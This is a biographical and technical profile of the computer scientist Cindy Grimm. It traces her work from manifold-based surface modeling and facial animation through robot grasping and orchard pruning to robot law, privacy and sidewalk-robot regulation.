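# Cindy Grimm: from computer graphics to robotics and robot law

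## Computer graphics at Brown, Microsoft Research and Washington University

Cindy M. Grimm is an American computer scientist and roboticist. She is a professor of mechanical engineering at Oregon State University, where she also directs the graduate program in robotics, according to her faculty page, *Cindy Grimm*, and a university seminar announcement, *State of the Robotics Program*. She now studies robots that grip and handle objects, mostly in agriculture, and the law and ethics of autonomous systems, machines that sense their surroundings and act on them without step-by-step human direction. She spent roughly the first two decades of her career in computer graphics.

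Grimm entered the University of California, Berkeley, in 1985 intending to study art, took a basic computer science class, and left in 1990 with degrees in both subjects. At Brown University she earned a master's degree in 1992 and then a doctorate under the graphics researcher John F. Hughes. Sources date the doctorate to either 1995 or 1996, but 1996 is the safer date. The department's register, Brown University's *PhD Theses*, lists the thesis under 1996, and a paper that she and Hughes published in 1995 cites it as still in progress. Her faculty page gives 1996 in its list of degrees but 1995 in its biography, and *Cindy Grimm’s research website* also gives 1995. She may have finished writing the thesis late in 1995 and received the degree the next year, which would explain the discrepancy.

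Grimm was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research from 1997 to 2000, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Model professor* (2009), or for two years, according to her own biography. She joined the university's computer science faculty in 2000 and stayed until 2012. In 2003 the National Science Foundation gave her a CAREER award, its grant for promising junior faculty.

### Surfaces from overlapping pieces

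Her thesis, *Modeling Surfaces of Arbitrary Topology Using Manifolds*, is about surface modeling, which means describing the shape of an object's surface mathematically so that a computer can draw, edit or measure it. A standard tool is the B-spline surface. The designer lays out a rectangular grid of control points in space, and a formula turns the grid into a smooth sheet that roughly follows it. Moving one control point bends only the nearby part of the sheet, and the whole sheet stays smooth.

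The sheet cannot always keep a regular grid when it closes up around an object. In a regular grid, four lines meet at every crossing and every cell has four sides. A closed grid with V crossings has 2V edges, because each crossing has four edges and each edge has two ends. It also has V cells, because each cell has four edges and each edge borders two cells. Crossings minus edges plus cells is therefore V − 2V + V = 0. By Euler's formula, that number is 2 for a sphere, 0 for a doughnut and −2 for a doughnut with two holes. A regular grid can therefore cover a doughnut, made by rolling up the flat sheet and joining it to itself, but it can't cover a sphere or a surface with more than one hole. On a globe, for example, the grid fails at the poles, where the lines of longitude meet.

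Modelers usually got around this by cutting the object into patches and joining them along their edges. Grimm and Hughes (1995), in *Modeling Surfaces of Arbitrary Topology using Manifolds*, compare this to joining pieces of stretchy fabric with a thin line of glue. Pulling on one piece moves its neighbor only at the seam, so the software must make the joint smooth again after each change. They instead overlap the pieces by a wide margin and glue them across the whole overlap, so that pulling on one piece also moves the other.

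Mathematicians call a shape that allows this a manifold. It looks flat close up, and overlapping flat maps can cover it. The usual comparison is a world atlas, whose flat pages together cover a round planet. A traveler crossing from France to Spain is on both countries' pages for a while. The two pages may draw the border area differently, but the traveler can use the place names to match points on one page to points on the other.

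The textbook definition of a manifold assumes the manifold already exists and describes it with charts, as a cartographer maps a planet on the pages of an atlas. A designer doesn't have the manifold yet, so Grimm and Hughes gave the first constructive definition, which starts with the charts and a list of rules for which points on different charts are the same. Gluing the charts together by those rules produces the manifold.

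To begin the construction, the user sketches a rough polyhedron. The software converts it into a second polyhedron with exactly four edges at every vertex, though its faces may have three, four, five or six sides. The software then makes one chart for each vertex, edge and face. A cube becomes a polyhedron with 24 vertices, 48 edges and 26 faces, which needs 98 charts. Vertex charts are unit squares, edge charts are diamonds with the left and right tips cut off, and the chart for an n-sided face is a regular n-sided polygon. Charts of the same type never overlap. Each vertex chart overlaps only the charts of the four edges and four faces around it.

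The next step is to define the transition functions, the rules for passing between charts. Each must be smooth and reversible, and going from chart i to chart j and then to chart k must lead to the same point as going directly from i to k. Mathematicians call this last requirement the cocycle condition, and it causes most of the difficulty. To get from an edge chart to a face chart, Grimm and Hughes slide and turn it. To get from a vertex chart to a face chart, they stretch a quarter of the square into a corner of the polygon with a projective transformation, the sort of distortion that perspective produces in a photograph. The cocycle condition then determines the rule from edge to vertex, which has to match the route through the face. But an edge has a face on each side, and the two routes disagree along the middle of the edge chart. Grimm and Hughes therefore make the face charts slightly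 smaller than they could be, which leaves a thin strip along the edge that no face chart reaches. Within this strip, the rule can change gradually from one route to the other.

At this stage the object has connections and no shape. To give it one, Grimm and Hughes place several control points on each chart. Every control point $G_s$ is a position in space, and with it goes a bump function $\hat B_s$ that is positive around one spot on the chart and falls to zero before the chart's boundary. They ask the reader to imagine piles of sand on the pages of the atlas. The surface point for a location $p$ on the manifold is a weighted average of the control points:

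$$Q(p)=\sum_s G_s\,B_s(p),\qquad B_s(p)=\frac{\hat B_s(p)}{\sum_r \hat B_r(p)}$$

Dividing by the total height of sand at $p$ makes the weights sum to one everywhere. Without this division, the surface would sag toward the origin where the sand was low and bulge where it was high.

A closed curve is a simpler example of the same method. In *Surface Modeling and Parameterization with Manifolds*, notes for a course at the graphics conference SIGGRAPH, Grimm and Zorin (2006) also use a circle made of four charts, but each chart carries a whole piece of curve instead of a set of control points. The numbers here are only an illustration. Four arcs, East, North, West and South, have centers at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each reaches 60 degrees to either side, so neighbors share 30 degrees. Position within an arc, t, runs from −1 to 1, and subtracting 1.5 converts a position on East to one on North.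 The location at 42 degrees is therefore t = 0.7 on East and t = −0.8 on North.

In this example, the East arc has the parabola (3 − 1.5t², 3t), and the other arcs have the same parabola after successive quarter turns, so North has (−3t, 3 − 1.5t²). At 42 degrees, the two arcs give slightly different points, (2.265, 2.10) for East and (2.40, 2.04) for North. The bump function is (1 − t²)², which is 1 at the center of an arc and 0 at its ends. It equals 0.260 for East and 0.130 for North, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.667 and 0.333. The blended point is (2.31, 2.08).

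Now suppose the designer raises the whole North piece by one unit:

| Location | Weight of East | Weight of North | Point on the curve | Point after raising North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1 | 0 | (2.83, 1.00) | (2.83, 1.00) |
| 42° | 0.67 | 0.33 | (2.31, 2.08) | (2.31, 2.41) |
| 48° | 0.33 | 0.67 | (2.08, 2.31) | (2.08, 2.98) |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 4) |

The change fades in across the overlap, leaving no seam to repair. Because this bump reaches zero with zero slope, the curve's direction is continuous all the way round. Smoother bumps give smoother curves, and the 1995 method allows any degree of smoothness.

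The overlaps also help with tasks other than drawing. A path that nears the edge of one chart is already well inside the next, so software can keep computing its direction without a special case at the border. Grimm and Hughes simulated a chemical reaction across a surface to grow stripes on it, and they fitted a surface to a laser scan of a ceramic rabbit. Their editor ran in real time on a workstation of the day. B-splines have a procedure for adding control points without changing the shape, but the new surfaces had no equivalent, so a finer version was similar to the original but not necessarily identical.

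Grimm's own project page at Oregon State University, *Problem overview*, calls the construction "a bit cumbersome and expensive" and warns readers off the equations for the shape. Her later work kept the blending of functions across charts but replaced the mesh-based charts. Grimm (2002), in *Simple Manifolds for Surface Modeling and Parameterization*, used a single standard manifold for each type of surface (plane, sphere, torus), onto which the software maps the designer's mesh. A follow-up in 2003 covered doughnuts with n holes using 2n + 2 charts. A two-holed shape with a hundred vertices needs 398 charts by the 1995 method, but the later method needs only six, however detailed the mesh. The later method also requires matching each mesh to the standard shape, which the project page describes as the bulk of the job. Grimm (2005), in *Spherical Manifolds for Adaptive Resolution Surface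 Modeling*, then let designers add finer patches anywhere on a sphere-like surface.

### Facial animation at Microsoft Research

At Microsoft, Grimm worked on modelling the human face. In *Making Faces* (1998), Guenter, Grimm and colleagues described a system that recorded an actress's facial performance and replayed it as a three-dimensional head.

They glued 182 small paper dots in six fluorescent colors to her face, lit her partly with near-ultraviolet light so that the dots stood out from her skin, and filmed her with six synchronized cameras. A laser scan of her head supplied the basic shape. For each dot, the software drew lines of sight from two cameras and took the point where the lines came closest as a candidate position. It rejected any candidate that fell more than two pixels from the dot when projected back into either picture. Tracking the dots over 3,330 frames was harder,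 since dots vanished behind lips and highlights on the teeth looked like white dots. Because neighboring patches of skin move together, the software estimated a missing dot's position from the motion of the dots around it.

The software used the dots' movements to reshape the scanned head into each expression. It also erased the dots from the video and merged the six views into one changing picture, which it wrapped around the head. A viewer could then watch the performance from any angle and at any size.

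Separating shape from color also made the pictures easier to compress. Because the model accounts for the movement of the face, the wrapped picture hardly moves, and most of what still changes from frame to frame is soft shading, which compresses very well. Guenter and colleagues got good-looking results at 240 kilobits a second, using a 512 by 512 pixel picture at 30 frames a second. Uncompressed, the same pictures in ordinary 24-bit color would take about 189 megabits a second, nearly 800 times as much.

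The system could replay the actress's filmed performance, but it did not make the face say anything new. She had to keep her head nearly still in a padded foam box during filming, and someone had to mark the dots by hand in one frame from each camera and click their positions on the scan. Judging by eye, the group found the result "surprisingly life-like".

### Washington University in St. Louis

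Grimm's work covered a wider range of subjects after 2000. She directed the Media and Machines Laboratory, whose members worked on graphics, computer vision and machine learning. She said their work had in common the use of real-world data from cameras, lasers and medical scanners. Her projects from these years included the developing heart, the effect of a bat's ear shape on its sonar, three-dimensional sketching, and interfaces for outlining organs in 3D medical images. She also drew on her art training in her work on art-based rendering, which applies an artist's methods to computer pictures, and in the code she wrote in 2002 to frame a robot photographer's shots. In 2009 she took charge of a National Science Foundation grant to move computer science lectures online and use class time for group work.

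The project with the clearest numerical results also began with painting. Painters brighten a figure or sharpen an edge to draw the viewer's eye to it. Grimm, her graduate student Reynold Bailey and Ann McNamara, then at Saint Louis University, wanted to draw the eye without leaving a visible change in the picture. *Subtle gaze direction* describes their technique, which relies on a difference between two parts of human vision. The fovea, at the center of the retina, sees fine detail over an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, while peripheral vision is blurry but reacts quickly. The software flickers the brightness or color warmth of a spot in the periphery, and the eye jumps toward it. An eye tracker detects the jump, and the software stops the flicker before the eye lands. Since the brain suppresses vision during these jumps, most viewers see only the unaltered picture.

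Mammography was an obvious use for the technique because training a radiologist takes years and even experts disagree with one another. *Subtle Gaze Manipulation for Improved Mammography Training* (Sridharan, Bailey and colleagues, 2012) describes a study that Bailey led from the Rochester Institute of Technology. The researchers recorded the path that an expert radiologist's eyes took across mammograms, then guided novices' eyes along it. Live Science's *Mammogram Readers Could Take a Cue from Film-Making* gives the design and the scores. The study used 65 images and 20 novices in four groups. Novices were right 52 percent of the time without guidance and 54 percent when cues led them along a random path. Accuracy was 65 percent for those guided along the expert's path and 69 percent for those whose cues pointed only to the suspicious regions.

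The random group serves as a control, and its score shows that flicker alone, or being made to look around more, did little. Washington University in St. Louis' *Visual nudge improves accuracy of mammogram readings* (2012) describes the expert-path group's advantage over both the unguided and random groups as significant, and adds that it persisted after the cues stopped, though the training had been brief. Still, each of the four groups had only about five people, and all of the expert guidance came from one radiologist. Percent correct also combines missed tumors and false alarms, which matter very differently to a patient.

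It is less clear what the novices gained from the expert's route. The group that went straight to the suspicious regions did at least as well, so perhaps most of the benefit came from directing the eyes to the right place and the order of the search mattered little, though a gap of four points between groups this small can't settle it. Anthony Maeder of the University of Western Sydney, who studies how people read mammograms, told Live Science that even experts do not follow the same path when they read the same scan twice. A single recorded path therefore seems a weak basis for teaching. This objection applies less to another use that Grimm suggested, in which detection software flags too many regions and the cues make sure that the radiologist looks at every one. She did not offer the technique as a substitute for training, and she said that more work would have to show whether longer practice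 has a lasting effect. In a related experiment, described in *Impact of Subtle Gaze Direction on Short-Term Spatial Information Recall*, Bailey, Costello and colleagues found that guided viewers were better at recalling how many targets a picture had contained and where they were.

Her biomedical work stayed closer to her thesis. Philip Bayly, a mechanical engineer at the university, was studying how the brain folds as it grows, using ferrets because they are small and have folded brains. Abnormal folding accompanies some severe disorders in people, such as lissencephaly, in which the cortex is smooth. One of Grimm's students used Bayly's data to build a picture of the mechanical forces involved. Grimm focused on the geometry and wanted software that could automatically track the same physical point on the brain from one scan to the next as the tissue around it grew and buckled. This is again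 a problem of matching points between surfaces, but the rules for matching have to come from the scans instead of a designer. The work was still under way when Washington University in St. Louis profiled her in 2009. She said that researchers could not yet get quickly from imaging data to geometric models they could query, and she expected to spend the coming years on that problem. Three years later she moved to Oregon State and into robotics.

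## The move to Oregon State, robot hands and orchard robots

### A robot photographer in St. Louis

Grimm worked on a robot about ten years before she moved into robotics. In 2001 she suggested to William D. Smart, a roboticist in her department at Washington University, that a robot could take photographs (Fredrix, *Robotic photographer will roam wedding to take candid shots*, 2002). Smart wanted a project that would interest undergraduates, who did much of the programming.

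The robot, Lewis, was a red cylinder about four feet tall that wandered through receptions with a video camera and a still camera on top. Grimm valued it as a platform for research that the public could easily understand. She told Washington University in St. Louis that it was never an attempt to replace human photographers (*Robotic photographer perfect for many occasions*, 2003).

To find people, the software searched the video for patches of skin color. *Picture Composition for a Robot Photographer* (Dixon, Grimm and Smart, 2003) explains that skin of all races falls within a narrow range of hues, so the software could ignore brightness. The team still had to mark skin by hand in five to ten pictures at each new venue. A patch of the right color might also be a poster or a flower, so the software checked its height. A laser scanner about a foot above the floor measured the distance D to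 whatever stood below the patch, usually a pair of legs. If the camera is at height H and the patch appears at an angle θ above the horizontal, the patch is at height H + D tan θ. The software rejected anything outside the range of 4 to 7 feet. With the camera 5 feet up, a patch 6 feet away and 5 degrees above the horizontal is about 5.5 feet off the floor and could be a face, but a patch 20 feet away and 10 degrees above the horizontal is about 8.5 feet up and would be rejected.

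The software then chose where the robot would stand. It divided the floor into 20-centimeter squares and scored each one, as Byers, Dixon and colleagues describe in *Say Cheese!* (2003). The best squares were about five and a half feet from a subject. A square lost points if one person blocked another from there, or if it was equally far from two people, since a pair in conversation would then appear as two profiles. The software framed the picture with faces about a third of the way down and a lone face slightly to one side of center. Because people rarely stay still for long, it accepted worse framing the longer it spent on a shot.

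These rules seem to continue an older interest of Grimm's. Her publication list, *Sitemap*, includes a 2001 paper on adjusting the composition of computer-drawn scenes the way a painter would.

At the SIGGRAPH conference in 2002, visitors printed or emailed 1,053 of the robot's 3,008 pictures, or 35 percent, compared with only 11 of 220 at a reception for science writers and 2 of 82 at a wedding. Byers and colleagues used this share as one measure of quality, but it probably depended more on how interested people were in the robot. The share was lower at the reception than at the conference even though Lewis had a better camera there. People who rated randomly chosen pictures for the group called roughly a third good or very good. David Laidlaw of Brown University, a photographer who had also published with Grimm, told Fredrix that some of the pictures had the heads cut off. He added that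 Lewis showed every picture it took, which even the best photographers don't do.

Scoring squares worked well only when few people were around. In a crowd, the subjects had usually moved by the time Lewis arrived, and wandering at random gave better results. Visitors also expected more of the robot than it could do. Smart, Grimm and colleagues report in *(Not) Interacting with a Robot Photographer* that people waved and talked to it, although it could not detect either. The face-finding software was so slow that the camera often swung past a face and then back. People found this double take engaging and took it as a sign of intelligence.

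### Oregon State and the problem of grasping

Grimm moved to Oregon State's School of Mechanical, Industrial, and Manufacturing Engineering in 2012 as a research associate professor. She became a regular associate professor in 2015 and a full professor in 2020, and by October 2023 she was directing the robotics program. Smart joined the same school, and the university lists the two as the faculty of its Personal Robotics Group. The university was still building up robotics when Grimm arrived. Kagan Tumer, who directs its robotics institute, said in 2024 that it had very little robotics even 15 years earlier.

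Her main subject became grasping and manipulation, a robot's use of a hand or tool to hold, move or change objects. A person can reach for a mug without knowing exactly where it is, because the fingers feel it and adjust. Touch sensors for robot hands are often expensive and unreliable, so many robots work from an estimate of the object's position. Contact is also difficult to model, because whether an object slips, tips or stays put depends on friction and on exactly where each finger lands. A small error in position can make the robot lose the object, since a finger that arrives early may knock it over before the others can push back. Swenson, Scott and colleagues attribute many failed grasps to such errors in *Improving Grasp Classification through Spatial Metrics Available from Sensors*.

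The group therefore studied the moment just before contact. *Using Geometric Features to Represent Near-contact Behavior in Robotic Grasping* (Dessalene, Ong and colleagues, 2019) looked for the measurements that best predict whether a grasp will succeed. Swenson and colleagues continued this work with a three-fingered hand. To capture "the shape of the space between the hand and the object", they started with 76 measurements, such as the object's size and its distance from each part of each finger.

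They simulated 135,000 grasps of bottles, bowls, boxes and other shapes, with random variation in the hand's position and the fingers' speed. The simulator recorded the measurements after one second and then lifted the hand. A grasp succeeded if the object rose 20 centimeters above the table, which happened 24 percent of the time. They trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict the outcome, and removed groups of measurements one at a time to find out which mattered. Using only twelve numbers, which gave the object's position, its size, and its distances from the outer finger segments, the forest was about 96 percent accurate, compared with 76 percent for predicting failure every time.

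The classifier was less accurate on the real hand. Its best version correctly predicted the outcome of 76 percent of 80 grasps, 51 of which succeeded. This was a modest gain over predicting success every time, which would have scored 64 percent. Swenson and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to differences between simulation and reality. When they simulated the same 80 starting positions, 40 percent had a different outcome from the real attempt, so the classifier predicted the real outcomes more accurately than the simulator that had supplied its training data.

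This work and Grimm's earlier research on surfaces both describe shape with a small set of numbers, but a connection between them is an inference. Her biography at Oregon State University puts 3D graphics first and robotics later, with no statement that one led to the other.

A robot hand may need to move an object it is holding without letting go. How well it does this depends on its motors and software as well as the design of its fingers, so a poor result doesn't show which of these caused the problem. In *Benchmarking a Robot Hand's Ability to Translate Objects Using Two Fingers* (2021), Morrow, Campbell and colleagues isolated the design by removing the motors and software. They printed two hands in plastic and had three people move the fingers by hand. Each person pushed a small cube as far and as straight as possible in eight directions, five times per direction, while an overhead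 camera tracked it. The eight paths look like an asterisk, and the group called the method the Asterisk Test.

To compare hands of different sizes, the group divided sideways distances by the hand's width and forward distances by its depth, which made the target 0.5 in the straight directions. The simpler hand, with one rigid segment per finger, could move the cube only from side to side, by 0.37 one way and 0.33 the other. The hand with two segments per finger could move it in all eight directions, by 0.35 to 0.37 sideways and away from the palm but only 0.23 to 0.29 back toward it. This hand also turned the cube more, averaging nearly 19 degrees in the worst direction, compared with less than 2 degrees for the simpler hand.

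The test also checks whether a hand works equally well in opposite directions. Morrow and colleagues compared pairs of directions on nine measures and called a pair symmetrical if fewer than a third of the measures differed significantly. By this rule, moving away from the palm (0.35) and toward it (0.25) were symmetrical. With three people and about 15 trials per direction, the comparison can easily miss a real difference, so the distances are more useful. A later paper, *Benchmarking Planar Rotation Capabilities of Robot Hands with Fingers* by Morrow, Campbell and colleagues, added tests of how far a hand can turn an object.

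### Picking and pruning fruit trees

In an orchard, every tree has a different shape, and sunlight interferes with many sensors. Grimm and Joseph Davidson, another Oregon State roboticist, have developed a robot that picks apples. Their early versions had finger-like grippers, but by November 2024 they had switched to suction cups, which are gentler on the fruit, according to Oregon State University's *The robotics powerhouse that is engineering the future*. Growers harvest apples for only a few weeks a year, so the laboratory also keeps artificial trees and fruit for experiments.

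Pruning is winter work and can account for a quarter of annual labor costs in densely planted apple orchards. A pruning robot has to map the tree, decide where to cut and move the cutter there without hitting anything. *Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Grimm and Lee, 2026) deals only with the movement. A person chooses the cut point, and a robot arm on a wheeled base has to bring the cutter to it. An attempt succeeds if the branch is between the jaws, within 7 centimeters of the chosen point, and the cutter is within 30 degrees of the correct angle in two directions. The trial ends at that point, before the robot makes the cut.

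They worked on apple and cherry trees that growers tie to wires so that each row forms a nearly flat, leaning wall. The usual method is to build a 3D model of the tree and plan a path through it, but cheap depth cameras work poorly in sunlight, and thin branches tend to vanish from the model or merge with their neighbors. Jain and colleagues instead put an ordinary camera on the robot's wrist and gave the controller the optical flow, a record of how far each point in the picture has moved since the last frame. As the camera moves, near branches shift more than distant ones, so the flow carries information about depth. It also leaves out most of the color and texture, so a controller can train on simulated pictures that don't look real. The controller also receives the cut point's location and the arm's position, and issues a new movement command twice a second.

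All of the training took place in simulation, which required trees. The group's software grows them by rules and, unlike ordinary tree-growing programs, also prunes them and ties them to wires each year. To bend a branch toward its wire, it uses the engineer's formula for a beam fixed at one end. For a branch of length L whose tip must move a distance δ, a point at distance x from the trunk moves by

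$$y(x)=\frac{\delta}{2L^3}\,x^2(3L-x)$$

If a grower pulls the tip of a 60-centimeter branch 16 centimeters to the wire, the middle of the branch moves 5 centimeters. The wood's stiffness cancels out of the formula, so nobody had to measure real branches. Grimm's background in describing shape probably helped most here, though the paper doesn't say so. Her publication list includes a 2005 Washington University thesis by Nathan Dudley on drawing computer-generated trees.

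The controller learned by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. It earned points for bringing the cutter closer to the branch, aiming it and turning the jaws to the right angle, plus a 3-point bonus for success. It lost 0.1 points for each half-second step and 0.1 for hitting a trunk, post or wire, but only 0.01 for brushing a small branch.

An untrained controller rarely succeeds by luck, so Jain and colleagues added examples from a conventional path planner. The planner had a perfect 3D model of each simulated tree and produced more than 4,000 successful paths for each type of tree. A controller trained only to copy these paths succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. Because the planner had the location of every branch, it might start turning the cutter before the branch came into view, and a controller with only a camera has no basis for making that turn.

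Their method, Hybrid-PPO, mixes the planner's examples with the controller's own attempts in equal parts. It weights each of the planner's movements by the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\mu(a\mid o)}$$

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the controller would choose movement a after observing o, and μ(a | o) is an estimate of the same probability for the planner. If the controller would choose a movement a fifth as often as the planner would, that movement counts a fifth as much. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect in each situation. Training makes a movement more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated and less likely if it turns out worse, even when the movement came from the planner. The method also limits how much the controller can change in one update, which keeps training stable.

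In simulation, Hybrid-PPO averaged 47.7 percent success over three training runs, compared with 41.4 percent for reinforcement learning alone. The difference was not quite statistically significant because the runs varied so much. The group's previous controller had succeeded 30 percent of the time. Much of the improvement since then may have come from moving the cutter into line with the robot's wrist, a simpler change that raised the share of cut points the arm could reach from 65 to 93 percent.

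Jain and colleagues then tested the finished controllers, one for each type of tree, in simulation, in orchards in Prosser, Washington, and on a tree built in the laboratory from real apple branches:

| Test | Cut points | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated apple and cherry trees | 3,000 | 49.9% and 46.0% |
| Apple orchard | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Cherry orchard | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| Laboratory tree, favorable points | 10 | 9 (90%) |
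| Laboratory tree, varied points | 15 | 7 (47%) |
| Laboratory tree, varied points, conventional planner | 15 | 4 (27%) |

The controller did better in the apple orchard than in simulation because the group chose safer points that were easier to reach. They say the orchard results are probably an upper bound. The cherry trees leaned more steeply than the simulated ones, and 13 of the 14 points were outside the region the controller had trained on. The 47 percent on varied points, which is close to the simulated figure, is probably the best guide to how the controller would do on an ordinary branch.

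The difference between the system and the conventional planner was three cut points out of 15, which could be chance, though the conditions favored the planner. The test was indoors, away from the sunlight that interferes with depth cameras, and a person supplied the cutter's final position. The planner failed mostly because its 3D model of the tree was poor. With a perfect model in simulation, the same kind of planner could reach 93 percent of the apple cut points and 95 percent of the cherry ones. Better depth software might therefore let the planner match or outperform the system, and Jain and colleagues suggest testing this.

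In the simulated apple trees, the cutter came close enough to the branch 97 percent of the time but met each of the two angle requirements only a little over half the time. On the real trees, 43 percent of the failures were safety stops, another 43 percent were timeouts, and the rest were collisions. The safety stops happened at positions where an arm can move its hand in some directions only by spinning a joint very fast. The simulated arm slowed down and passed through these positions, but the real one shut itself off. The wrist camera can't see the rest of the arm, so the controller can't detect when the elbow is about to hit a branch. The simulated branches were rigid, whereas a real arm can often push a branch aside.

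The robot is also slow. A successful approach took 41 seconds on average, while a person makes about one cut a second and 10 to 50 cuts per tree. Even if every attempt succeeded, the arm would need 7 to 34 minutes for a tree that a worker finishes in under a minute.

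## How she came to robot law: privacy, public space and We Robot

Grimm does not appear to have published an account of why she took up law, though her research website lists ethics, law and policy among her fields. She did most of her work in this area with Smart, starting with how people react to a robot in their home and moving on to the rules a city might set for robots on its sidewalks.

Much of it took place around We Robot, an annual conference on robotics, law and policy where lawyers and engineers discuss each other's papers. The law professors Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr founded it in 2012, the year Grimm moved to Oregon State. Smart took part from the start. For the first conference, he and the law professor Neil Richards wrote a paper on how the law should treat robots.

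It is harder to say when Grimm joined in. The columnist Wendy Grossman, who has attended nearly every We Robot, writes in *Is the juice worth the squeeze?* (2021) that Smart and Grimm had both argued since 2012 that a device acting on the physical world is very different from anything lawmakers had regulated before. But the conference history accompanying Grossman's column *Predatory inclusion* (2025) first mentions Grimm under 2018. She was certainly involved by 2017, when she, Smart and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog presented a theory of fault at We Robot, later published as *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

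### Privacy and the person driving the robot

A telepresence robot lets a person drive it and look through it from a distance. In *Privacy in Human-Robot Interaction*, a draft for We Robot, Rueben and Smart (2016) pointed out that the driver can move around someone else's space and handle the things in it, unlike a person on a video call. Grimm was not a co-author of that draft, but she joined Matthew Rueben, Smart and the psychologist Frank Bernieri for an experiment published the next year.

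*Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues, 2017) defines privacy as the control people feel they have over the informational, physical, psychological and social sides of their lives. A robot affects informational privacy when it photographs a letter, physical privacy when it rolls into a bedroom, and social privacy when it makes being alone difficult. Questions about a person's beliefs affect psychological privacy.

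The group wanted to know how much people's judgment of a robot depends on who they think is driving it. They ran four online studies with paid participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant read a paragraph introducing the driver, watched a short animation of a two-armed robot in a home, and rated statements about it. The robot had no screen to show the driver's face, so the versions with a familiar driver and a stranger differed only in the paragraph.

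| People analyzed | What the robot did | Who was driving | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Opened the refrigerator and looked inside | A sister or a home appraiser | More comfort with the sister |
| 41 | The same | A sister and a home inspector | More comfort with the sister |
| 61 | Made a move in a chess game | A friend and a stranger from a chess website | Higher ratings for the friend |
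| 65 | Looked at the viewer, looked in a desk drawer, picked up a family photo, looked into a messy bedroom | A close friend and a new acquaintance | More privacy concern about the acquaintance |

The differences were large. In the first study, comfort was 0.85 standard deviations higher with the sister, and in the chess study, one set of ratings was about 1.5 points higher for the friend on a nine-point scale. The first study is valuable because each person saw only one driver. In the other three, everyone saw both, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. But only the fourth study asked about privacy directly, so the evidence on privacy comes from people who saw both drivers.

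Rueben and colleagues also looked for several effects that they did not find, or found only in part:

- The driver's name made no difference. It seemed to matter in the chess study, but the cause was an uneven split of participants between the groups.
- The order of the two drivers had no consistent effect. In the second and third studies the gap was larger for people who saw the familiar driver first, but not significantly so. In the fourth it was larger for people who saw the stranger first, and significant on one of four privacy measures.
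- The effect of the introduction did not detectably wear off over the four videos of the last study. Only about 16 people saw a given video in a given position, though, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed.
- People worried less about the second driver they saw than the first on only one privacy measure, which concerned someone going through their belongings.

Trust in the driver explained at most a quarter of the variation in any privacy measure, so something else about a stranger must also matter. The robot's actions mattered too. Of the 65 people in the last study, 45 ranked the video of the robot searching the desk drawer as the most worrying, and only two chose the video of it looking at them.

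Nobody in these studies had a real robot in their home, and the animated robot moved more capably than real ones could. Rueben and colleagues addressed their advice to researchers and designers and proposed no law. Still, the results suggest a difficulty in writing one, because a rule that lists what a robot may do in a home would apply equally to the sister and the appraiser, whom residents apparently treat differently.

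### Showing lawyers what sensors measure

In April 2018 Smart and Grimm ran a workshop the day before We Robot. An Uber test car had recently killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Grossman's *Late, noisy, and wrong* (2018) is a first-hand account of the session, which began with Smart's claim that all sensors are terrible. A sensor measures only something physical, usually an electrical current, and the engineer relies on a chain of assumptions to infer what they care about, such as whether a person is in the way.

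Smart had a group of people act out a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The device sends out a pulse and counts how many times a crystal vibrates before the pulse bounces off something and returns. It counts only whole vibrations, so it can't measure any time shorter than one. If the crystal vibrates a billion times a second, for example, the device measures distance in steps of about 15 centimeters, because light travels about 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second and has to go out and back.

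Detection also depends on what the pulse hits. Smart and Grimm had built an art installation that used a sensor of this kind to detect people's legs, and it failed in Portland because so many visitors wore black jeans, which presumably reflected too little light. Their robot photographer in St. Louis had also used a laser near the floor to find people's legs. For a lawyer, this means that a robot required to "detect pedestrians" may detect some and miss others because of what they are wearing.

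The session also covered software that learns from examples. If every picture of an Audi in its training set shows the car from the same angle, the software may not recognize an Audi seen from a different angle. Software that has learned only the categories "Abraham Lincoln" and "zebra fish" has to label a cat as one or the other.

These demonstrations became a regular part of the conference, and from 2020 to 2023 Grimm led a $500,000 National Science Foundation project that tested the idea behind them. Grimm, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting quality law and policy for robotics*, set out to improve communication between technical and legal experts. They reasoned that lawmakers often don't know what robots can do, and that roboticists make this worse by describing machines in human terms. This explains the project, but not why Grimm herself took up the subject. In slides from the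 project's second year, Grimm and colleagues proposed that people can reason correctly about a robot's failures without learning how its parts work. They also suspected that saying a robot "detects" something, instead of the usual "sees", would make people less likely to treat the robot as human.

In a 2023 poster, Grimm and colleagues reported that handling a toy robot helped people reason better about what happens when a robot is wrong about its own location. People already had a good idea of how object detection was likely to fail because they had used everyday apps. Demonstrations may therefore help most with the parts of a robot that have no counterpart on a phone.

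### Rules for robots on sidewalks

By 2021, several American states had passed laws on sidewalk delivery robots. Grimm and colleagues argued that these laws dealt mostly with size and weight and neglected safety, privacy and liability. Pennsylvania, for example, let robots weigh up to 550 pounds and travel at up to 12 miles an hour, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. At that speed, a robot whose sensors lag by half a second travels almost nine feet before it begins to react.

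In *On the Practicalities of Robots in Public Spaces* (2021), Grimm and the legal scholar Kristen Thomasen proposed a way to write better rules. Their method starts with an ideal rule, written without regard to how anyone would build a robot that obeys it, and an ideal robot, designed without regard to the law. Lawyers and engineers then work out what technology the rule would require, what it would cost and what would happen when it failed, and they adjust both the rule and the robot. They aim for the strongest set of rules that still allows a viable product. Sometimes even the weakest acceptable rule requires more than a robot can do by itself, which Grimm and Thomasen treat as a research problem for both law and robotics.

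Thomasen (2020) had already argued in *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space* that, ideally, lawmakers should never put a robot's entry into a public space ahead of people's shared access to it.

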